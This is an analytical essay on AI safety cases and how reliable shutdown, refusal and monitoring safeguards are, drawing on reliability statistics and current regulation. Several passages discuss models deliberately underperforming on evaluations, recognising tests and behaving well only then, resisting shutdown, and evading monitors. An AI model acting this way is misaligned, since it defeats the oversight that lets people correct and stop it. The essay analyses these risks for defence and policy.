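In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that if mature evidence is years away, companies could publish rough rules straight away and improve them. He writes that one would want to know several things to judge whether AI will help someone make a biological weapon, including which steps of production it helps with, for which weapons and for what kinds of people, how to recognise a model with that ability, and which measures would keep the help from people who should not have it. Solid empirical answers may be out of reach until a clearly dangerous system exists, by which time the risk may already be significant. Some people would stop AI development until risk management matures, and others would leave it unregulated until then. Karnofsky finds both positions less appealing because the wait could last decades.

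He compares the companies' frameworks to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a firm releases to learn from its faults. He accepts that such commitments will often be vague and poorly justified. He suggests that critics focus less on these flaws and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer are much less patient in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They published the review with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves. They examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) the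 company would accept, or included a process for estimating it.

Much of Collman and colleagues' criticism concerns words that the companies left out. A framework might describe measures for models that "pose" a severe risk, when the company can know only which models it has assessed as posing one. This matters because a test shows only the least that a model can do. If a model fails to design a pathogen during an evaluation, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have found the right way to ask, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. They also found an inconsistency in Anthropic's policy of March 2025. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unevaluated, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason to estimate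 high uncertainty, and does not justify leaving the risk out.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Karnofsky warns companies not to confuse their early rules with risk management in a mature industry, and Collman and colleagues complain that companies present the two as the same. A company could go some way towards satisfying both by admitting in its framework that "this is a first attempt, and we think there is a 20 per cent chance that our tests miss a dangerous ability". The 20 per cent might be little more than a guess, and a company could choose a flattering number, but stating it would let critics ask where it came from.

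Learning by iteration requires mistakes that people survive. A developer can find a weak refusal and repair it within days, but it cannot learn in the same way from a pandemic. Revisions can also either strengthen or weaken a framework. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it withdrew its pledge to pause, so the number of revisions is weak evidence that a framework is getting better.

OpenAI has replaced the version of its *Preparedness Framework* that Collman and colleagues reviewed. The 2025 edition allows the company to deploy a model with "High" capability only once safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For the higher "Critical" level, the same standard applies during development. The framework gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The developer has to persuade its own leaders, who accept or reject recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory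 Group, and a board committee provides oversight.

### How the standard rises with the stakes

A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong a safeguard has to be. Suppose that deploying a model brings a total benefit of B, and that the developer expects n demands on the safeguard while the model is in use. On each demand the safeguard works with probability q. If it fails, the loss is L. The expected number of failures is n(1 − q), so the expected loss is n(1 − q)L. Deployment pays only if B is at least that large, which means

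q ≥ 1 − B/(nL)

Suppose the benefit is $1 billion and n is 0.1, or one expected demand for every ten such deployments. If a failure would cost $100 billion, then nL is $10 billion and the safeguard must work at least 90 per cent of the time. If a failure would cost $1 trillion, it must work at least 99 per cent of the time. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the required reliability is zero, so deployment would break even with no safeguard. Each tenfold increase in the potential loss reduces the acceptable probability of failure on demand to a tenth. With the same $1 billion benefit, a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the illustrative level in *Affirmative safety*, would be the break-even point for a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy.

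The required standard of proof, like the required reliability, rises with the possible loss. If a shutdown mechanism either works every time or has a hidden flaw and never works, then q is the probability that it has no flaw. The regulator needs to be 90 per cent sure of this if the loss would be $100 billion and 99 per cent sure if it would be $1 trillion. "More likely than not", the usual standard in civil courts, is enough only for losses up to $20 billion. The 95 per cent that the citizens' groups wanted at Oyster Creek would be enough up to $200 billion. No single percentage suits every case, which partly justifies the NRC's refusal to name one.

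The formula also shows why a developer's private judgement is a poor guide. A company worth $50 billion cannot lose much more than that, however much damage it does. If it received the whole $1 billion benefit, its shareholders could expect to gain from deployment once the safeguard worked 80 per cent of the time. The public faces a possible loss of $1 trillion, so it needs the safeguard to work 99 per cent of the time. The company could therefore, in good faith, accept a safeguard that fails twenty times as often as the public can accept.

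Even when the expected benefits of deploying now exceed the expected losses, the developer may do better to wait and improve the safeguard. Suppose a few months of work would cost $100 million in lost benefits and raise q from 0.99 to 0.995. If $1 trillion is at stake, the improvement reduces the expected loss by $500 million, so the delay is worthwhile. If $100 billion is at stake, the reduction is only $50 million, and the developer should deploy now. The objection that delay has costs is therefore sometimes right, but it becomes weaker as the potential loss grows.

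These figures all assume risk neutrality, which treats a one in a thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than the certain loss of $1 billion. People who buy insurance don't think this way, and governments probably shouldn't either. If society regards the trillion-dollar loss as three times as bad as its dollar value implies, the required reliability rises from 99 per cent to about 99.7 per cent. Human extinction may have no finite dollar value, in which case q would have to equal 1 and no safeguard could qualify.

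Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) face the same problem in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and apply a principle from British safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires whoever is responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This gives the developer something it can do, but does not by itself settle whether the remaining risk is small enough.

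The formula also assumes that a safeguard either works completely or fails completely. A shutdown that takes two hours instead of one may still prevent most of the damage. If a mechanism fails on 10 per cent of demands, but each failure allows only a tenth of the $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is the same as for a mechanism that fails completely on 1 per cent of demands. A developer with a safeguard that can partly fail therefore needs evidence about both how often it fails and how much damage each failure allows.

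The estimate of n is the most likely to be wrong, because there is no record of such emergencies to count. Suppose two equally credible experts disagree, one putting n at 0.01 and the other at 1. The expected loss depends on the average of their estimates, 0.505, rather than on a compromise such as 0.1. With $100 billion at stake, using the average instead of 0.1 raises the required reliability from 90 per cent to 98 per cent, and nearly all of that increase comes from the more pessimistic estimate.

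Multiplying n by the failure rate is also valid only if the two are unrelated, and they may well be related, since a model that is more likely to cause an emergency may also be more likely to resist shutdown. Suppose it is equally likely that n is 0.01 and the safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time, or that n is 0.19 and it fails 19 per cent of the time. On average, n is 0.1 and the failure rate is 10 per cent, so at $100 billion per failure the deployment appears to break even. But the true expected loss is $1.81 billion, nearly twice the benefit.

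These numbers show which disagreements matter, but a regulator should not expect to read an answer directly from them. If two people differ by a factor of ten about the potential loss, they will also differ by a factor of ten about the failure rate they can accept, even if they agree on every fact about the safeguard.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is the usual form in which a developer would try to meet such a standard. The proposal by Buhl and colleagues applies to companies that build frontier models, not to those that only build products on top of them. For the one-hour shutdown, the main claim would be that the developer can stop every hosted copy within sixty minutes of an order. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, namely that the inventory lists every copy, that the stop command works on every type of machine, and that someone with the authority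 to use it is always on duty. Each of these needs evidence, such as a comparison of the inventory with the company's computing bills, logs from drills, and staff rotas. The developer also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. If a log shows that the command worked in March, the developer needs a further reason to conclude that it will work in November, such as that it repeats the drill after every major change to the system.

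A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, such as a drill in which one copy ran for three hours. Others cast doubt on the evidence. For example, the logs might record when staff sent the command rather than when the copies stopped. A third kind challenges the inference from the evidence. Even accurate logs can't support a conclusion about a model that resists if the model in the drills did not resist. The developer can respond with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. If none of these is possible, it should leave the defeater in the document as an open doubt for the decision-maker to weigh.

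Defeaters make the burden manageable because the developer only has to answer the specific doubts that it and its reviewers can find, rather than rule out every conceivable failure. When a reviewer raises a plausible new doubt, the developer must again produce evidence. But this means that a safety case is only as good as the search for defeaters. It leaves out the failures that nobody thought of, which are a major worry for Collman and colleagues. The company's staff may not look very hard for reasons to delay their own product, so it helps if some of the searchers come from outside the company.

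In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, partly to complement its safety cases. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, is to assess: that training did not incentivise models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the fourth claim were false, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence for the third, because the record might look the same whether or not a model had tried. The agreement lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

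### Cases written after the decision

According to Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, most AI safety cases borrow the name but not the method of safety cases in older industries. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In such industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Much of the work on AI safety cases instead justifies releasing a finished model on the grounds that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Nobody would accept this reasoning for an aircraft engine. Although engineers test how an engine copes with hitting a bird, it is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout the design.

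A full safety case for an AI model would therefore cover decisions made long before release, such as whether the developer tried to reduce dangerous abilities by changing the training. It would record who accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the logic of existing work. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

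Their criticism of existing practice holds without their proposed alternative, which is still only a sketch. The sketch covers two hazards and uses evidence from published research rather than from a particular model. It attaches no probability to its main claim, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, so it does not show how to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

Safety engineers have long complained about "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision their organisation has already made. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades,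 and that the work had become a box-ticking exercise.

An AI developer with a launch date faces a similar temptation. An outsider can check for it by asking whether the company wrote the case before or after it decided to launch, and whether any case has ever led to a refusal. If none has, the record alone can't show whether the company's systems were all very safe or the reviews were a formality.

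### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

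The timing answers part of the York group's criticism, since the developer would have to make its argument while it could still change the model. A model can also do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face had shown two months earlier. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, do not cover the use of a model inside the company or its release to the public. Their recommendations include not rewarding models for cheating on tasks, measuring how often models recognise that they are being tested and blocking the run if that rate passes a set threshold, and storing transcripts of what models do in a form nobody can alter. The transcripts matter for the burden of proof because a record that the model or the staff could edit would be poor evidence in an investigation.

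Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The training team would therefore have to persuade the most sceptical reviewer, and the default would be not to train. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This arrangement is demanding on paper, but the reviewers all work for the same company and read the same document, so they are likely to miss some of the same problems, and nobody outside the company has to be persuaded.

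By 18 November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is some evidence that the process can delay a release, though it does not show whether a safety case led to the decision or only recorded it afterwards.

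### What current rules require

The law requires less than *Affirmative safety* proposes. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | On whom | What the developer must do | Standard for the safeguards | If the evidence is inconclusive |
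|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (safety and security chapter) | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Assess the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office | "Acceptable", by criteria that the company sets in advance, with a safety margin | The company should not proceed, but it needs no prior approval; the authorities can intervene later |
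| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | None beyond the company's own framework | The company may release the model; the attorney general has to prove a violation |
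| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers, on much the same definition | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | None beyond the company's own framework | The company may release the model; the state has to prove a violation |

All three rules require developers to produce evidence, but none requires them to persuade an official before release. The EU code comes closest, because signatories must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer apply, much as they would in a safety case. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further in one respect, by prohibiting the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

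A company can meet several of these duties with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the California law and the EU's AI Act. It covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Much of the judgment about whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate therefore still depends on what counts as "sufficiently minimized" risk.

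SB 53 largely lets companies decide what their frameworks promise, and precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. If a developer publishes a sixty-minute limit and promises quarterly drills, the attorney general can check whether it complied, and the developer may have to pay up to $1 million for a violation if it skips the drills. Catching a violation is much harder if the developer promised only to "maintain appropriate shutdown capabilities." Unless the law or a regulator specifies what a framework must promise, a cautious company lawyer will recommend the vague wording.

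## What tests can show about rare emergencies

A developer that commits to quarterly shutdown drills and passes all four in the first year has done what it promised, but four passes are weak evidence that shutdown would work in a real emergency. A mechanism that failed half the time would still pass all four drills in about one year out of sixteen.

### What a clean record rules out

The natural measure for a safeguard that sits idle until an emergency is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on an occasion when it has to work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system as an example. Equipment that runs continuously, such as an autopilot, is usually measured by failures per hour instead.

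Call the probability p. If every demand is a separate trial with the same p, the safeguard passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean record counts against high values of p, because a bad safeguard would probably have failed at least once. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would have given the record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest p that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the upper limit is

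p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for more than about twenty tests the limit is roughly 3/n.

One success, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, excludes only failure rates above 95 per cent. Four drills without a failure exclude rates above 53 per cent, and twelve exclude rates above 22 per cent. The careless developer's forty drills, if recorded honestly, exclude rates above 7 per cent. Excluding rates above 1 per cent would take 299 tests without a failure, or 75 years of quarterly drills, and excluding rates above 0.1 per cent would take 2,995.

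The limit is not an estimate of the actual failure rate. A mechanism that has passed four drills may well work 999 times in 1,000, but four drills are too few to distinguish it from a mechanism that fails a third of the time.

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 1 per cent limit from 299 to 473. The developer will presumably also repair whatever went wrong, which makes the earlier results harder to use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and they see no way to be confident that it hasn't without another long run free of failures.

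These numbers are very different from the reliability other industries ask for. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, sorts safeguards into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels for safeguards needed no more than once a year are as follows.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Clean tests needed to show the level's upper limit | Time at one test a week |
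|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 7 months |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 57 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 574 years |

With quarterly drills, a developer would need more than seven years to reach even SIL 1. Companies rarely reach the higher levels by counting tests. The standard instead recommends development practices that become stricter with each level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, though another part of it says such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it astonishing that users of the standard still had not agreed what following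 the practices for a given level allows a company to claim about a system's reliability. If an AI developer advertises a "SIL 2" shutdown mechanism, a regulator should ask whether the label describes how the company built it or how often it fails.

### Four assumptions

The formula works only if the tests resemble real demands, the trials are independent, the system does not change, and somebody notices every failure. All four conditions are harder to meet for AI than for ordinary software, where Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, already consider them very demanding, even for a failure rate of one in a thousand.

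Tests should be a random sample of the demands that will arise. For everyday refusals, a developer can draw that sample from real traffic. Emergencies have no traffic to sample, so someone has to imagine them, and the formula then describes how the safeguard handles imagined emergencies. Those results do not transfer easily to real emergencies. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. There is no obvious reason this would be easier for a language model.

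Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose a developer tests refusals with 300 prompts that are really 30 requests, each in ten wordings. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 prompts are then equivalent to about 55 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who starts with weak evidence and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. This assessor eventually becomes less confident in the system as it passes more tests. This can happen because near-identical tests would also produce a long run of successes.

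A developer that updates its shutdown software every month and tests it every week never has more than about five results for the current version. Some older evidence may carry over if the update is small. Engineers in other fields build trust this way, by making modest improvements to a proven design. But Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Further training can also alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer didn't mean to change. Automated tests help because a developer can repeat thousands of them after each update, but drills that involve people are much harder to repeat.

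The last assumption depends on the grader. If grading software misses half of a model's harmful answers, 299 apparently clean tests support a limit of 2 per cent, not 1 per cent. If it misses every harmful answer of one type, the tests set no limit on that type. Poor records can also hide failures. If the careless developer's forty successes came from fifty-five attempts, the mechanism failed 27 per cent of the time, nearly four times the limit that the clean record seemed to support.

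### Models that recognise a test

Staff in an announced drill know it is a drill. Models can sometimes recognise a test too, from the wording of a prompt or from details of the computer system they are working in. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts of both kinds and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would assign the higher probability to the actual test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the people in the study scored 92 per cent. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit.

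One figure measures how well a model can spot a test when asked, and the other measures how often it mentions the possibility unprompted. A regulator would most like to know how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it, which neither figure measures. Both figures also come from models that are now old, and newer ones may well be better at spotting tests.

Recognition undermines a test only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 30 of 299 clean tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would restore the 1 per cent limit. But if the model recognises every test, no number of tests can set a limit, and the developer usually cannot tell whether the model recognises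 all of them or only most. This is a practical reason for the rule in OpenAI's September guidelines that blocks a training run when the measured recognition rate is too high, since above some rate the other safety tests stop being informative.

Tests of emergencies are probably the easiest for a model to recognize as tests. A request for a recipe looks the same in a test as in real use, but a scenario in which a model discovers that it is about to be shut down and also finds the administrator's password looks contrived.

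### Attackers choose the input

A low average failure rate offers little protection against attackers, because they choose the input and need only one that works. Suppose one harmful prompt in a million gets past a model's refusals. A random sample of 2,995 harmful prompts would almost certainly include none that do, and the developer could truthfully claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

Even an attacker who guesses blindly is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If a safeguard fails on 1 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The 1 per cent limit comes from the same calculation.

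Engineers can often test something under more stress than it will ever face. If a beam holds ten tonnes, it will hold five. At Oyster Creek, the extra 0.064 inch of steel was reassuring because thicker steel is stronger. But software usually fails on particular combinations of inputs, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, not because some identifiable stress became too great. Bloomfield and Rushby describe invisible changes to a photograph that make an image classifier give a completely different answer, and small stickers that make it misread a traffic sign. A model that refuses an obviously dangerous request may therefore comply with a milder or oddly worded version of it.

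Developers hire people to attack their models, a practice called red-teaming. If a skilled team finds nothing in 1,000 hours, the developer has learned that a bypass is hard to find for people with that team's skill, time and access. This can support a claim about how much effort an attack would take, but it doesn't give a probability of failure, because nobody knows how many people will attack the model or how good they will be. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that red-teaming, random testing and similar methods "deliver very low confidence", using aircraft control software as its standard of comparison. For a model that could at worst embarrass its owner, 1,000 hours of failed attacks is probably enough.

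### Faults that wait for a demand

A shutdown mechanism can break long before anyone needs it. For example, a password might expire, or an engineer might move some copies of the model to machines that the stop command does not reach. Because nobody is using the mechanism, the fault stays hidden until the next test or emergency.

If such faults arise at a rate of r per year and the developer tests every T years, then a fault arises in any one interval with a probability of about rT, as long as rT is small. On average it arises halfway through the interval and lasts for the remaining T/2. The mechanism is therefore out of action for a fraction of the time equal to

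rT × (T/2) ÷ T = rT/2

This fraction, the average unavailability, is also the chance that the mechanism is broken when an emergency occurs at a random moment. At 0.2 faults a year, or one every five years, the chance is 10 per cent with yearly tests and 0.8 per cent with monthly tests. A developer who switches from yearly to monthly tests therefore reduces it by a factor of about twelve without changing the safeguard's design.

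The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that staff repair it at once. Suppose the monthly drill stops only a test copy of the model, and so finds only 80 per cent of faults. The other 20 per cent arise at a rate of 0.04 a year and accumulate. Over five years, they alone disable the mechanism about 10 per cent of the time, so the monthly drills are no better than one complete test a year. A developer with a limited budget might do best with frequent partial drills and an occasional full one.

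The formula also assumes that faults and emergencies are unrelated. This may be wrong in the cases that matter most, because a single software update could both break the stop command and cause the emergency.

Some faults are present from the start but cause errors only in rare conditions, so frequent drills under ordinary conditions won't find them. In some large software systems that Littlewood and Strigini mention, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Testing tends to find frequent causes of error first, so its returns diminish. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, testing increased nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

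### Layers that fail together

If one safeguard is not reliable enough, developers can add more. Suppose a harmful request has to get past a model's refusals, then a monitor, then a person who can shut the model down, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats all three layers at once, such as an intruder with administrator access. This common-cause failure happens on 1 per cent of demands. The remaining failures, 9 per cent for each layer, coincide on about 0.07 per cent of demands. In total, all three layers fail together on about 1 per cent of demands, ten times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce that total, because the shared cause would defeat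 it too, so the developer should spend its money on addressing the shared cause instead.

Layers can fail together even when they have no component in common. Suppose three teams each build a filter separately, and 10 per cent of harmful requests are unusually hard to recognise. Each filter misses 55 per cent of the hard requests and 5 per cent of the rest, so it misses 10 per cent overall. If the filters failed independently, all three would miss the same request 0.1 per cent of the time. Instead they do so 1.7 per cent of the time, because the hard requests are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why programs by different teams fail together more often than independence would predict. Another is that people make similar mistakes.

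The best-known experiment on whether different versions of a program fail independently, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, used 27 versions of the same program. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, reports that the versions ran on a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of them. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than chance would allow, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that different versions together can be more reliable than a single one, though there is disagreement about how much more.

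AI safeguards often have a lot in common. A developer may use one model to monitor another trained on much the same data, so a request that confuses one may well confuse both. The monitor and the stop command may depend on the same cloud account. If the model itself is the threat, the skills it would need to evade a monitor overlap with those it would need to block a shutdown.

Measuring how often the layers fail together again requires many tests. To show that all three fail together on less than 1 per cent of demands, a developer needs 299 tests of the combined layers without a joint failure. Testing each layer separately is much easier, but it provides no information about joint failures unless the developer assumes the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example with two faulty programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would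 fail together about once in ten billion hours. But even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures.

### The limit of testing

In 1993 these problems led two pairs of researchers to conclude that nobody can show very high reliability by testing alone. They were considering aircraft software, which regulators expected to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such system each would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophe over thirty years.

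They then ask what a person who knows nothing else about a system can conclude from t hours without a failure. The chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s), so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent. To have an even chance of a further billion hours without a failure, someone would first have to watch the system run without one for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years.

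Butler and Finelli reached similar figures by a different method. For a system that should fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one expected failure. They also showed that building several versions of a program does not solve the problem. A calculation that assumes the versions fail independently can give a very low probability of failure, but testing that assumption to the same level would take as long as testing the whole system.

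The argument is sound, but people often overstate it. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had not proposed any such limit. What testing can show depends on the system, the budget, and the confidence required.

How much this limit matters for AI depends on the claim. If the stakes call for a shutdown mechanism that works 99 per cent of the time, 299 clean tests would be enough, and a developer that automated most of the procedure could run them in a year. *Affirmative safety* gives an illustrative risk level of 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean tests if a regulator applied it to a single safeguard. No developer could run that many drills, but a computer can easily send millions of prompts.

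With prompts, however, the number of tests soon stops being the main source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini had already noticed that once faster computers could simulate enormous amounts of testing for other software, engineers had to worry about whether the simulation and the grading were right. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a set of prompts omits the kind of attack that matters, then even if the model passes a million tests, we cannot be more than 95 per cent sure that it would withstand that attack.

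### Starting from better evidence

The 50 per cent result applies to someone who starts out knowing nothing about the system, but engineers have usually read the code, checked the design, and seen how similar systems behaved. Regulators approve aircraft software mainly on this kind of evidence, with testing in support.

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Few people can defend a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience can introduce unjustified optimism. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence.

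Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rule of thumb based on this method. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10n hours without failing. The chance is at least about 96 per cent, whereas someone who knew nothing about the system beforehand would put it at 9 per cent.

Nearly all of the 96 per cent comes from the prior rather than the short test. Anyone who is 95 per cent sure that a system has no faults must already think it at least 95 per cent likely to run indefinitely without failing. If the initial confidence is only 50 per cent, the same clean test supports a figure of about 60 per cent. The method is useful because it shows how much of a conclusion depends on evidence from outside the tests, and a regulator can then ask to see that evidence.

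A developer might have a strong prior that its stop command will work, because the command can be a short program that several engineers check line by line. It has almost no prior grounds for confidence in a model's refusals. Nobody can confirm by reading a model's weights that no harmful prompt will succeed, and for most models somebody has already found one that does. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), a conservative assessor who has seen a failure rules out the possibility that the system was free of faults. With some priors, no amount of failure-free operation afterwards, even an infinite amount, can restore the required confidence.

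A company's history is another possible source of prior evidence, though a weak one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if nothing is known about a development method except that it succeeded in all of n projects, its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten projects, that is 92 per cent. Few AI developers have trained ten frontier models by the same method, and it can take years to learn whether a safeguard was a success.

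Developers can also start with a weaker safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe bootstrapping, in which a company initially shows only that a system is safe enough for its first year, when few copies are in use. A year of operation without failures then supports a stronger claim about the second year. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the initial risk must already be tolerable, and that operation only lowers the estimate of it. For AI, the approach suits a model that a developer releases to a few customers and leaves unchanged. It works poorly for emergency safeguards, because a year in which nothing triggers them adds no successes to their record.

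### Guards simpler than the AI

If nobody can establish that an AI system is reliable, the developer can add a simpler component, which engineers call a guard, and make the safety claim about the guard instead. The guard monitors the system as it runs and intervenes when the system's behaviour exceeds a set limit. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-piloted drone. The operator need not trust the AI to stay inside a permitted area if a conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is leaving and take over the controls.

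Adding a guard to an AI system can greatly reduce the risk of failure. Suppose the AI fails on 10 per cent of demands, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the guard has no faults. Even if a faulty guard would fail every time the AI did, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 10 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. Multiplying is reasonable here because the 1 per cent is the chance that the guard has any fault at all, which does not change from one demand to the next. But the calculation is too optimistic if a single mistake, such as misunderstanding the hazard, could have affected both the AI and the guard.

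A guard also needs its own reliable information about what is happening. If a car's emergency system relies on the same AI to detect pedestrians as the rest of the car does, both will miss any pedestrian the AI fails to detect. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never predicted her path. For a language model, the equivalent mistake would be to use a monitor that reads only the model's own summary of what it did.

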